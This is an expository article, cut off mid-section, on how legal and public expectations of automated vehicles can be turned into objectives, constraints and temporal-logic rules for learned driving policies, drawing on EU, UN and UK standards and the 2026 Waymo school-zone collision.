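# Turning accountability into objectives and constraints for learned driving policies

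## What it means to hold a learned driving policy to account

A driving policy is the function that maps what an automated vehicle perceives to what it does next. Its output may be a manoeuvre such as a lane change, a trajectory for the next few seconds, or a direct command to the steering and throttle. The policy is part of the automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task without a human driver while the system is active. Engineers used to write much of the policy by hand, but increasingly they train it on recordings of human driving or by trial and error. A policy trained in either way is called a learned policy.

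Accountability is the duty of an identifiable party to explain the vehicle's conduct to someone entitled to judge it, and to bear the consequences. A human driver usually carries most of that duty alone, because the person who chose to overtake can say why and pays the fine. With a learned policy, the choice comes from a function whose parameters a training algorithm fitted long before the journey, and the people who ran the training were not present when the vehicle overtook. Manufacturers and researchers try to address this by writing a driver's duties into the training, as objectives for the policy to maximise and constraints for it to satisfy. The central difficulty is how much of the duty those objectives and constraints can capture.

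### How a policy learns to drive

Suppose a car approaches a zebra crossing at 25 mph while a pedestrian waits at the kerb. The *state* describes that moment by the car's speed, its distance from the crossing and the pedestrian's position. An *action* is anything the policy can output, here braking or driving on. The *reward* is a number that the training program assigns after each action, say minus one point for every second the trip lasts. A *cost* is a separate number that counts something unwanted, such as 1 each time the car drives over the crossing in front of a waiting pedestrian. A *constraint* limits the cost, for instance to an average of no more than 0.01 per trip.

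The reason for keeping cost apart from reward shows up in the arithmetic. Imagine that the designer uses no constraint and simply deducts five points for failing to yield. Stopping takes eight seconds and loses eight points, so the policy with the highest score drives on. A deduction of nine points fixes this case, but the policy will still drive past anyone who needs ten seconds to cross. With a constraint, the designer states the tolerable rate of failure and the training algorithm looks for the best policy within it:

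$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big] \le d$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $r_t$ and $c_t$ are the reward and cost at step $t$, $d$ is the limit, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many trips. A problem of this form is called a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). A limit of 0.01 still allows one failure in every hundred trips, although the duty to give way makes no such allowance.

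Training uses one of two basic methods, or both in turn. Imitation learning adjusts the policy until its actions match those that an expert driver took in the same states. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes this method as simple and efficient, with no reward to design. But the paper also notes that the policy may meet situations missing from the recordings, and that it may learn to rely on a feature that accompanied the expert's action without causing it. The policy also copies bad habits, so if the recorded drivers roll through stop signs, the policy that imitates them most closely does too.

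Reinforcement learning (RL) trains the policy by trial and error, mostly in simulation, to maximise the expected sum of rewards. It can discover behaviour that no expert demonstrated, but it needs a great deal of practice, and the behaviour it learns depends on the reward. For example, *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) trained a policy in traffic made up of copies of itself, with no explicit reward for yielding at stop lines. The paper then tested the policy in 63 scenarios in which one vehicle approached on a main road and another on a side road with a stop line, timed to collide if neither changed speed. It found no evidence that the policy used the stop line.

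Many recent driving policies are vision-language-action models. They add a component called an action head to a model already trained on images and text. The action head turns that model's internal representation into driving actions. Hu and colleagues write this as $a_t = H(F(x \mid \theta))$, where $x$ is the inputs, $F$ is the vision-language model with parameters $\theta$, and $H$ is the action head. Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026) built a small model of this kind in *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*. It receives a camera image, a navigation instruction, and the car's speed and other readings as text. It returns a throttle value between 0 and 1, a steering value between −1 and 1, and a passage of reasoning in English. The team fine-tuned it by imitation, then by RL.

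That passage of reasoning may not explain why the car steered as it did, even if it reads like the explanation that accountability calls for. One output head produces the controls and another produces the text, and the first stage of training matched the text to reference annotations. More generally, Dagda and colleagues point out that neither imitation nor RL checks driving against the traffic code, because imitation measures agreement with demonstrations and RL measures whatever the designer chose to reward. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026) goes further and names learning driving behaviour implicitly from data as the main reason automated vehicles often break traffic law.

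### One collision, four separate judgements

People use "accountable", "responsible" and "liable" almost interchangeably, but the differences, which often matter little for a human driver, matter a good deal for a learned policy. *Compliance* means that the vehicle's behaviour follows a stated rule, whether or not anyone is harmed. *Responsibility for harm* is the share of a collision or injury attributable to a road user because of what it did or failed to do. *Liability* is the legal duty to compensate for harm or accept a penalty for it. *Accountability*, as defined above, is the duty to explain and bear the consequences.

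A collision in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026 shows how the four differ. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, gives the basic facts. At about 8:30 a.m., a driverless car operated by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, was travelling at 17 mph past a queue of stopped cars near an elementary school. A nine-year-old got out of the last car in the queue and quickly crossed mid-block between two vehicles. The Waymo braked but hit her. She reported minor injuries.

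The car was 8 mph under the limit, because the collision happened in a 25-mph school zone. Its compliance just before that is less clear. An adjacent 15-mph zone had ended only about 40 feet earlier, which a car covers in 1.6 seconds at 17 mph, and the NTSB's account does not give the car's speed inside that zone.

Responsibility for the harm is harder to settle. According to Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026), police said the child had entered the road outside a crosswalk and away from the crossing guard. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) adds that the car slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and that a fully attentive human would have hit the child at about 14 mph, according to the company's own model. Both points favour the car, but Waymo's comparison covers only the reaction after the child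 appeared. The federal road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is also examining how the car was driving before then. It opened its investigation with the notice *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), to determine whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the time of day and the children nearby.

Waymo's own figures show why the approach speed matters. Under constant braking, the square of the speed falls in proportion to the distance covered. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph reduces the square by $17^2 - 6^2 = 253$, and $\sqrt{253}$ is about 15.9, so the same braking over the same distance would have stopped a car that started at 15 mph. This rough calculation ignores the child's own movement, and the NTSB has yet to determine a probable cause. Still, it is plausible that the car kept to the limit and that a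 slightly more cautious approach would have avoided the collision.

Liability depends partly on whether the law requires fault. Boch, Hohma and Trauth (2022), in *Towards an Accountability Framework for AI*, explain that under the European Union's 1985 product liability directive, then in force, a producer owed compensation for damage caused by a defect in its product, regardless of fault. Under such a law, a manufacturer may have to pay even if its engineers took every care. If the law instead requires negligence, an injured person may get nothing even if the car could have stopped.

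Waymo had to account for the collision before anyone had settled fault. Boch and colleagues, following the political scientist Mark Bovens, treat accountability as a relationship between an actor and a group to which it must justify its conduct. Here the actor was Waymo, which reported the collision to NHTSA the same day. NHTSA later demanded a brief explanation of the system's decision-making in every collision or potential traffic violation under review, and a count of complaints, claims and lawsuits. Waymo's formal reply reproduces these questions, but the spaces for the answers are blank in the public copy, so the public has seen much less of the company's explanation than the regulator has.

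Crash totals alone are therefore a poor measure of responsibility. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) reviewed federal data and found that Waymo had reported 186 crashes in Los Angeles County by early October 2026. Waymo's car was standing still in 82 of them.

### Who answers when nobody is driving

A court cannot fine a neural network, and a fine would not change the network's next action anyway. A person or company has to be held responsible instead, and the law has been slow to establish which. Popular Science's *What happens when driverless cars break the law?* explains that a parking ticket goes to the car's registered owner, whoever parked it, so existing law already covers robotaxi companies. Waymo received 589 parking tickets in San Francisco in 2024, totaling $65,065 in fines. Tickets for moving violations, however, are meant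 for a driver. GeekWeek's *Zmiana przepisów. Co się dzieje, gdy samochody autonomiczne łamią prawo?*, a Polish report, describes how police in San Bruno, California, stopped a robotaxi for an illegal U-turn and spoke to a company representative through the car's loudspeaker, but could not legally issue a ticket.

California has since identified the manufacturer of the driving technology as the accountable party. Under California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), in force since 1 July 2026, an officer who observes an alleged violation may issue the manufacturer a notice. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) then investigates, and The Washington Times (2026) reports that it may restrict, suspend or revoke the operating permit of a company that cannot fix the problem. In November 2026 the department barred Waymo's driverless cars from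 the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard", as Kelety (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*.

None of this acts on the policy directly. A human driver who loses a licence, or fears losing it, has a reason to slow down, but a policy will not respond that way unless an engineer changes the examples it imitates, the reward it maximises, the constraints it must satisfy, or the software that screens its actions on the road. The manufacturer's duties affect the policy through the training specification, meaning the data, reward and constraints taken together. If a duty is missing from the specification, the company can still lose its permit for breaching it, but the duty will influence the driving only by luck or through a safeguard outside the policy.

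### The claim that a compliant vehicle cannot be responsible

In 2015 Rizaldi and Althoff, in *Formalising Traffic Rules for Accountability of Autonomous Vehicles*, proposed a short route from rules to responsibility. The two researchers, at the Technical University of Munich, treated traffic rules as engineering requirements. If we can prove that a vehicle always satisfies them while it operates, they argued, then nobody can hold it responsible in a collision. They took five highway rules from the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a widely ratified treaty of 1968, and wrote them as logical formulas $\Phi_1$ to $\Phi_5$. A vehicle complies when

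$$\rho, E \models \Phi_1 \wedge \Phi_2 \wedge \dots \wedge \Phi_5$$

which means that its behaviour $\rho$, as a black box might record it, makes all five formulas true in the road environment $E$.

Reaching a verdict on responsibility from that line requires three premises. The first is that the rules are complete, covering every duty a driver has. Rizaldi and Althoff left out city streets, with their pedestrians and cyclists, and did not claim to cover the whole Convention. A formula can also leave out part of a single rule. Their third rule requires a driver to adapt speed to the road, the weather, other vehicles and the signs, but their formula requires only that speed stay below the posted limit. A car doing 17 mph in a 25-mph zone satisfies the formula, but NHTSA's question about caution in Santa Monica concerns the kind of judgement that the formula leaves out.

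The second premise is that a procedure can check the rules unambiguously. This is easy for brake lights, which must be on whenever acceleration is negative, and the pair report a proof that their procedure for checking this rule is correct. They concede that "visibility" and "safety reasons", which also appear in the rules, are hard to define precisely. Learned policies raise a further difficulty, because the procedure examines a finished recording, while the argument requires the vehicle to comply *always*, including on future journeys. Proving something about every output of a large neural network is much harder than checking a log.

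Finally, compliance has to guarantee that the vehicle is not at fault. The first rule in the 2015 formulas tells road users to avoid damage to others, and Rizaldi and Althoff formalize it as a requirement that the space the car occupies never overlap with anyone else's. A car that another driver hits from behind at a red light breaks this rule. A vehicle that satisfies all five formulas has therefore never been in a collision, so the promise that it will not be responsible for one is trivially true. Without the first rule, the promise is no longer trivial, but it needs further justification, because a car may obey the remaining rules and still fail to avoid a crash that a careful driver would have avoided. Strict liability does not depend on fault at all. Rizaldi and Althoff listed consultation with legal experts as future work.

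A weaker version of the proposal survives these objections, namely that proof that a vehicle kept to a precise rule is useful evidence in a dispute about a collision. The stronger version depends on its premises, and each needs a separate test. Completeness must be tested against what the law and the public demand, and checkability against vague wording and imperfect sensors. Testing the premise about fault requires a definition of responsibility that does not assume the answer.

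### From expectation to behaviour

People expect a car to drive gently past a school when children are arriving. Someone must first turn that expectation into a standard, in a statute or a regulator's guidance. Engineers then express the standard in measurable terms, such as speed, distance from the gate and time of day, and write a rule that a computer can evaluate. They also decide which rule gives way when two conflict, for example when slowing sharply would risk a rear-end collision. The rule enters training as a reward, a constraint or a set of demonstrations, and the trained policy will follow it to some degree. A safety filter, which checks each action the policy chooses while the car is driving, may catch some of the remaining failures. Afterwards, an authority can use the vehicle's records to compare what happened with what it expected, and the manufacturer has to respond.

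According to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 because its cars could pass school buses that were displaying flashing red lights or extended stop arms. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the update had worked, since most of the incidents had occurred after Waymo said the fix was in every affected car. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

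## What the law and the public require of the vehicle's behaviour

Before a legal duty can enter a training specification, an engineer has to decide what kind of mathematical statement it is. A ban on passing a stopped school bus is a *prohibition*, so the engineer counts each violation and sets the permitted total to zero. A speed limit is a *numerical limit* on something the car can measure. "As safe as a careful driver" is a *comparison*, so the engineer needs to estimate both the careful driver's risk and the policy's. "Human life comes first" is a *priority*, which ranks two aims without setting a sufficient level for either. Regulators use all four forms, sometimes in neighbouring lines of the same annex.

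### Numbers and priorities in the EU regulation

The standard with the most numbers is the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). It sets conditions for type approval, the permission a manufacturer needs to sell a vehicle model in the European Union. It covers fully automated vehicles that run in a predefined area, on a predefined route or in a car park. Annex II lists what the automated driving system must do, and Annex III lists the traffic scenarios in which an approval authority checks it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended it in March 2026 but did not change Annex II.

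Annex II requires the system to comply with the traffic rules of the country of operation. Legislators wrote these traffic codes for people, and the codes differ between countries. The engineer still has to translate every rule into a form the system can follow. Annex II also requires "safe speeds" and "appropriate distances" from other road users but gives no figure for either.

Another clause requires the system to give "the highest priority to the protection of human life". Read literally, this means the policy should choose the fastest or smoothest action only from among those with the lowest risk to anyone's life. But all driving carries some risk, so a policy trained on the literal reading would stay parked. A workable version needs a threshold for acceptable risk, and Annex II gives none for an individual manoeuvre. Further clauses restrict how the system may weigh one life against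 another.

Some clauses are nearly ready for use in training. Where no specific traffic rule applies, a vehicle meant for standing or unbelted passengers must keep its combined horizontal acceleration within 2.4 m/s² and the rate of change of that acceleration within 5 m/s³. The vehicle can measure both at every step. However, it may exceed these limits in an emergency.

Annex III goes further and separates the collisions that the system must prevent from those it may only be able to soften. Suppose another car cuts in ahead. The time to collision (TTC) is the gap divided by the closing speed $v_{rel}$. The automated car must avoid a crash whenever, at the moment of the cut-in,

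$$\mathrm{TTC} \ \ge\ \frac{v_{rel}}{2\beta} + \rho + \frac{\tau}{2}$$

Here $\beta$ is the strongest braking assumed in the regulation, 6 m/s² for an ordinary car. Braking at that rate takes a distance of $v_{rel}^2/2\beta$, which the car would cover in $v_{rel}/2\beta$ seconds at its original closing speed. The car also needs $\rho = 0.1$ seconds to start braking and $\tau = 0.3$ seconds to reach full force, and this gradual build-up adds about half of $\tau$ to the threshold. At a closing speed of 30 km/h, the threshold is 0.94 seconds. For a shuttle with standing passengers, which may brake at no more than 2.4 m/s² in this scenario, it is 1.9 seconds. The duty applies only if the other road user was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before cutting in.

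The regulation also limits what the automated car may impose on others. When the car turns across oncoming traffic, it must leave enough time for an oncoming driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at no more than 3 m/s². At 50 km/h, that driver would need about 53 metres to stop, a distance covered in 3.8 seconds at that speed.

The EU regulation's requirement for pedestrians depends on whether the car could see them. The car must avoid anyone who crosses in plain view at up to 5 km/h, as long as the car itself is doing no more than 60 km/h. If something hid the pedestrian, the car must cut its speed by at least 20 km/h before impact. This second rule gives an odd result for the Santa Monica collision, in which the child came out from between stopped vehicles. By the company's account, the Waymo slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph, a reduction of roughly 18 km/h or a little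 more. The regulation does not apply in California, but on a literal reading the car would have needed to slow to 4.6 mph or less before hitting the child to pass. A car that arrived at 50 km/h and hit her at 30 km/h would have just met the requirement.

The clause covers only the speed lost, so training a policy on it alone would not encourage the vehicle to slow down beforehand. Annex II adds that duty by requiring "anticipatory behaviour" around pedestrians and cyclists, including those the car cannot yet see, but does not quantify it.

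The 2026 amendment is stricter about valet parking. It caps the speed at 30 km/h and requires the car to avoid *all* collisions with anyone or anything in its path. In practice, this means the speed limit depends on sightlines. With the braking figures above, a car at 30 km/h needs about 8 metres to stop. If a child could step out 3 metres ahead, the car would have to be travelling at less than 17 km/h. The manufacturer chooses the maximum speed and the safety distance for each kind of car park, and the approval authority sets the pass mark.

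Manufacturers may also depart from the scenario parameters in Annex III if they document their assumptions and support them with data from vehicles in service. The manufacturer remains responsible for the system's safety throughout its lifetime, and approval does not shift that responsibility to the authority.

### The careful driver in the UN texts

In June 2026 the UN's vehicle-standards forum approved the first global rules for automated driving systems, in two versions. UN Regulation No. 185 binds the countries that apply it, which are expected to include the EU members and Japan, and those countries recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 falls under a different treaty, whose members include the United States and China. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes such regulations as non-binding templates.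 According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each member should start the process of adopting a new GTR in whole or part, and must explain in writing if it decides it cannot.

UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the rules were expected to enter into force within about a month. The official timetable for Regulation No. 185 is longer. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July, and the regulation becomes binding after six months unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object. It could therefore become binding around 30 January 2027 at the earliest.

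Both texts require safety at least equal to that of a "competent and careful human driver". They contain far fewer numbers than the EU regulation. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the January draft of the GTR, quotes the rule that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision" and notes that the draft sets no quantitative performance requirements. The manufacturer must instead present a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is free of unreasonable risk. It must also run an audited safety management system and monitor its vehicles in service. According to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026), Japan's representative, speaking for the drafting group, told the forum in March that the texts rely more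 on these processes than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

The word "cause" improves on Rizaldi and Althoff's first formula, which a car violated even when it was hit from behind at a red light. It also makes the rule much harder to compute. A simulator can detect when two vehicles touch, but determining which one caused the contact requires a definition of causation, which the clause does not include.

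"Competent" and "careful" are also different tests. Waymo's comparison with an attentive human in Santa Monica concerns competence, but even with better brakes, the car could still have been approaching too fast to count as careful.

The UN experts have largely let manufacturers choose the method of comparison. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposal under which a company may compare its system with a model of a reference driver, assess its behaviour directly, or do both. The proposal does not presume that any approach is better. Consumer Reports (2026), the American consumer organisation, objected to this kind of flexibility in its comments to NHTSA, arguing that a hypothetical driver is not enough without objective criteria for measuring equivalence, and that a safety case could become a paperwork exercise without independent review.

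It is not settled whom the car must protect. In May 2026 the group Sentient Futures proposed adding animals to the definition of "other road user", and some experts asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects. An engineer who writes "for every road user, keep a safe distance" needs to know what counts as a road user, because that determines how many constraints the policy must satisfy.

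Learned policies raise problems that the drafters have only begun to address. Working papers collected by GlobalAutoRegs show that Japan asked in October 2026 whether systems that use one AI model for the whole driving task need their own requirements, since it is hard to see how such a model reached a decision or to find the root cause of an accident. A British paper from the same meeting lists requirements in Regulation No. 185 that have no matching assessment provision. The forum plans at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029.

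Retraining also complicates certification. GlobalAutoRegs' *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024) summarises a UN recommendation that AI software updates should not significantly change certified functions without renewed certification. Under this recommendation, a policy that kept learning in customers' cars would need renewed certification once its driving changed significantly. Retraining in the laboratory may also alter every parameter of a network, and an authority can learn little about whether the driving has changed by counting the altered parameters. The Netherlands has suggested auditing how a company develops and tests its AI, which would avoid the need to approve each updated model.

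### Britain's ten principles

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle passes the "self-driving test" if its maker intends it to travel autonomously and it can do so safely and legally. The Act leaves much of the meaning of "safely" to a Statement of Safety Principles. The Department for Transport published a draft of the Statement for consultation in *Automated vehicles* (June 2026).

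Principle 1 requires vehicles to follow traffic law and the Highway Code, the official guide for road users. Principles 2 to 5 cover controlling the vehicle, responding proactively to hazards, adapting to the road and weather, and behaving predictably. Under Principle 6, automated vehicles should improve road safety for everyone, and under Principle 7, they should interact safely with all road users, particularly the most vulnerable. Principle 8 covers the emergency services. Principle 9 limits the vehicle to the conditions its makers designed it for, and Principle 10 requires its design, including the choice of human driving data, to suit the territory.

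Principle 9 is the easiest to formalise. Engineers call the permitted conditions the *operational design domain*, and a program can check whether the road type, the light and the weather fall inside it, provided that the sensors report them correctly. Principle 6 has a less obvious mathematical form. It rules out a "disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users", which suggests a separate constraint for each group $g$:

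$$R_g(\pi) \le (1+\varepsilon)\,R_g^{\text{human}} \quad \text{for pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists and so on}$$

$R_g(\pi)$ is the risk that the policy creates for group $g$, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest increase in that risk that still counts as proportionate. A policy that halved injuries to car passengers but raised injuries to cyclists by a third could reduce total injuries and still fail the requirement. The draft gives no value for $\varepsilon$.

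There is no comparable formula for hazards, predictability or consideration towards vulnerable people. No principle automatically decides whether a vehicle passes, because the Act only requires the Secretary of State to have "particular regard" to the principles when judging it. The department also left explainability out of the ten principles because it thought other parts of the regulatory system could deal with it better. A vehicle could therefore satisfy every principle even if nobody could explain why it braked, which matters when accountability means a duty to explain.

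The Act requires principles that aim for safety equal to or higher than that of careful and competent human drivers, and the draft adopts "equal". In an earlier government consultation, 56% of respondents favoured the careful and competent standard and 39% opposed it. Some wanted a higher standard, while others doubted that the vehicles could meet even this one. For the new draft, the department commissioned six public workshops in three places. Participants moderately supported the standard, and supported it more once they understood that it was higher than the average driver's. They often found "careful and competent" ambiguous, and one suggestion was to use the advanced driving test as a benchmark. A separate study by DG Cities found that a standard above careful and competent could significantly increase public support.

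American opinion also leans towards strictness. In a survey of 2,130 US adults in December 2024, Consumer Reports found that 68% wanted stricter safety standards for automated vehicles than for ordinary cars, and 3% wanted looser ones. In the same survey, 59% strongly supported a "vision test" to show that the vehicle detects and responds to people and objects as well as a human would. These figures suggest that a vehicle that only matched the average driver would disappoint many people, but they don't establish how much stricter the standard should be.

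The department rejected a stricter standard partly because nobody has defined one that regulators could measure, and partly because it would go beyond the UN rules and might delay vehicles that could save lives. It also considered a numerical target, such as a given percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but Britain has no large fleet from which to collect the evidence. A benchmark would have to allow for differences between roads and for unreliable collision records from some police forces. The Secretary of State must also decide before the vehicles have driven enough miles to produce useful collision figures.

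The draft therefore relies on behaviours that an examiner can observe. *Automated vehicles* argues that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the vehicles together will be as safe as such drivers. That inference is reasonable for people, because someone who drives smoothly and gives cyclists room can almost certainly also recognise a child in a Halloween costume. A learned policy may drive smoothly but fail to recognise the child, because nothing in its training guarantees that the two abilities come together. The consultation accepts that automated vehicles may introduce different risks, so the behavioural test needs to be checked against what happens on the road. The Act does provide for an annual assessment of the fleet's performance.

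### Standards for behaviour and standards for outcomes

A behaviour standard applies to what the vehicle does in a given situation, whether or not anyone gets hurt. It requires $a_t \in A_{\text{careful}}(s_t)$ at every step, where $a_t$ is the vehicle's action and $A_{\text{careful}}(s_t)$ is the set of actions a careful driver might take in state $s_t$. An outcome standard limits the harm over many trips without specifying how the vehicle must drive. It requires the expected number of deaths per hour to stay below some limit $\lambda$.

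The EU regulation contains an example of such a limit. A footnote to Annex II suggests $10^{-7}$ deaths per hour of operation, or one in ten million hours, as an indicative criterion for bringing a system to market. Manufacturers may use another measure if they can justify it. Showing by driving alone that a fleet meets this figure takes a very long time. If deaths occur independently at a rate $\lambda$, the probability of seeing none in $T$ hours is

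$$P(\text{no deaths}) = e^{-\lambda T}$$

To be 95% confident that the true rate is below $10^{-7}$, a company needs this probability to fall to 0.05, which requires about 30 million hours without a death. A thousand cars driving ten hours a day would need more than eight years. The company would update its software in that time, and after each update the earlier hours might no longer count. Injuries and minor collisions happen more often, but they are only indirect evidence about deaths.

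Imitation learning suits a behaviour standard. The engineer collects recordings of careful and competent drivers and trains the policy to minimise its disagreement with them:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big]$$

$D$ is the set of recordings, and the expression is small when the policy $\pi_\theta$ gives high probability to what the human did. Nobody has to define "considerate around cyclists", because the drivers demonstrate it. But the average weights every moment equally, so a policy can match the drivers during thousands of hours of lane-keeping and differ from them in the one second when a child appears, while its overall score hardly changes.

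Reinforcement learning more naturally suits an outcome standard. The engineer assigns a penalty to collisions and lets the algorithm find any way of driving that keeps the expected total low. It might learn to watch all four corners of a junction at once. But the algorithm can learn only from collisions that its simulator produces, and the resulting policy may drive in ways that other people find baffling or rude. Engineers can also apply reinforcement learning to a behavioural standard by penalising each breach of a rule, or apply imitation learning to an outcome standard by dropping recordings that ended in a near miss.

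A regulator that wants to answer for both individual cases and total harm needs a standard for behaviour as well as one for total harm. A fleet could meet the EU's indicative figure and still pass stopped school buses every week, as long as few children happened to be crossing, but this would violate a behaviour standard. However, an examiner could watch a policy perform every listed behaviour correctly and still miss a fault that occurs once in a million hours.

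### Negligence and product liability

Approval standards apply before and during deployment, while liability law decides who pays after somebody has been hurt. Negligence law examines conduct. The injured person has to show that the other party owed a duty of care, fell short of what a reasonable person would have done, and thereby caused the injury. The American judge Learned Hand expressed the second step as an inequality in 1947. A party is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden $B$ is smaller than the probability of the harm, $P$, multiplied by its size, $L$:

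$$B < P \times L$$

Slowing from 17 to 15 mph for the last 200 metres before a school adds about three and a half seconds to the trip, so $B$ is tiny. $P$ is also tiny on any one trip, but $L$ may be a child's life. Courts seldom calculate these values, and there is no agreed figure for $P$ at a particular school gate. Still, the inequality shows why obeying the speed limit does not always defeat a claim of negligence.

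Under product liability law, the injured person has to show that the car was defective, which in many American design cases means identifying a safer alternative that the manufacturer could reasonably have adopted. An expert can point to a bolt that should have been thicker, but a claimant challenging a learned policy may need access to the training data, the simulator and the network, and even then no single parameter is the defect. The EU's 1985 product liability directive required the claimant to prove the defect. Its replacement, adopted in 2024, expressly covers software and lets a court presume a defect where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

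William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, and Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, have proposed a simpler route, in which the law would treat the automated system as a "computer driver" with the same duty of care towards other road users as a human driver. If a person who drove the same way would have been negligent, the computer driver would be negligent too, and the manufacturer would pay. Someone hit by an automated car that ran a red light would have to prove that it ran the light, as in any other traffic case, but would not have to find the error in the network. They could still bring a product liability claim as well.

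The standard helps accountability because it applies to the particular collision, so a company could not answer a claim by pointing to its good average safety record. It also gives engineers a body of decided cases about what careful driving involves. The main objection is that a human is an awkward standard for a machine with different strengths. A car with sensors on every side might be able to avoid a cyclist whom no careful person could have seen, but failing to do so would not be negligent under the human standard, and the claimant would have to fall back on product liability. The car might also make a mistake that no sober human would make, and a court would have little trouble calling that negligent even if the fleet as a whole were safer than people. Some manufacturers will think this unfair, but human drivers face the same rule, since years of safe driving do not excuse running a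 red light.

A duty of care sets a standard of behaviour, but courts decide what it requires after the event. An engineer training a driving policy cannot put "what a judge would consider reasonable" into a cost function, so they have to choose measurable substitutes in advance.

### Candidate constraints

The substitutes below are one possible translation of the main clauses. In each row marked "no", the suggested constraint covers only an easily measured part of the duty.

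| Clause | Form | Candidate constraint | Obvious formula? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: comply with national traffic rules | Prohibition | Zero violations of each rule in the local code | Partly; each rule needs its own translation |
| EU: comfort limits for standing or unbelted passengers | Numerical limit | $\sqrt{a_x^2+a_y^2} \le 2.4$ m/s², rate of change $\le 5$ m/s³ | Yes, with an exception for emergencies |
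| EU: avoid vehicles that cut in | Numerical limit | No collision if $\mathrm{TTC} \ge v_{rel}/2\beta + \rho + \tau/2$ | Yes |
| EU: highest priority to human life | Priority | Keep risk to life below a threshold first, then optimise the rest | Partly; no threshold for a single manoeuvre |
| EU: anticipate hidden pedestrians | Behaviour without a number | Speed low enough to stop within the visible distance | **No** |
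| UN: do not cause a collision | Prohibition | Zero collisions that the vehicle caused | **No**, until someone defines "cause" |
| UN and Britain: as safe as a careful and competent driver | Comparison | $R(\pi) \le R(\text{careful driver})$ | Partly; the driver's risk is unknown |
| Britain, Principle 3: respond to hazards proactively | Behaviour without a number | Begin braking within a set time of detecting a hazard | **No** |
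| Britain, Principle 5: behave predictably | Behaviour without a number | Limit how far actions depart from a model of what others expect | **No** |
| Britain, Principle 6: no disproportionate risk to any group | Comparison | $R_g(\pi) \le (1+\varepsilon)R_g^{\text{human}}$ for each group | Partly; no value for $\varepsilon$ |
| Britain, Principle 7: be considerate to vulnerable people | Behaviour without a number | Minimum passing distance and maximum passing speed | **No** |
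| Britain, Principle 9: stay within design limits | Prohibition | Operate only while conditions are inside the design domain | Yes, if the sensors can detect the conditions |

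## Writing traffic rules as formulas a machine can check

Section 4(1) of Germany's road traffic regulations, the Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung (StVO), requires anyone driving behind another vehicle to keep enough distance to stop safely if that vehicle suddenly slows down or stops. A program that checks a trajectory has only positions, speeds and lane boundaries, so someone has to define "behind" and "enough distance" in those terms.

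In *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (2020), Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues wrote German motorway rules as temporal logic formulas. For each rule, they first collected the legal sources, including the StVO, the Vienna Convention, court decisions and advice from lawyers. They then restated the rule in precise everyday language so that a lawyer could check it without reading any mathematics. Finally, they defined the terms and wrote the formula.

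The restatement already adds a time limit to the law. If another car cuts in and leaves too small a gap, the automated car has three seconds to restore it. The StVO leaves room for this exception, because it requires the distance only "as a rule", but it sets no time limit, so the team chose one.

### From terms to a formula

A *predicate* is a statement about the vehicles that is either true or false at a given moment. The other car is *in front* if its rear bumper is further along the road than the automated car's front bumper. The two cars are in the *same lane* if they have at least one lane in common, and a car that straddles a line counts as being in both lanes. A *cut-in* is happening while the other car straddles the line, is partly in the automated car's lane and points towards it. The automated car keeps a *safe distance* if the gap is larger than

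$$d_{\text{safe}} = \frac{v_e^2}{2b_e} + v_e t_d - \frac{v_o^2}{2b_o}$$

Here $v_e$ and $v_o$ are the speeds of the automated car and the car ahead, $b_e$ and $b_o$ are the hardest braking each can manage, and $t_d$ is the automated car's reaction time. The first two terms give the distance the automated car needs to stop, and the last gives the distance the other car covers while braking. Maierhofer and colleagues set $b_e$ to 10 m/s², $b_o$ to 10.5 m/s² and $t_d$ to 0.3 seconds.

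The rule also has to hold over time. *Temporal logic* adds operators for this to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not". In *linear temporal logic* (LTL), $\mathrm{G}\,\varphi$ means that the statement $\varphi$ holds at every step from now on, and $\mathrm{F}\,\varphi$ means that it holds at some later step. LTL can put events in order but has no direct way to express a duration. *Metric temporal logic* (MTL) solves this by attaching a time interval to each operator, so that $\mathrm{O}_{[0,3]}\,\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ held at least once in the past three seconds. With these pieces, the whole rule fits on one line:

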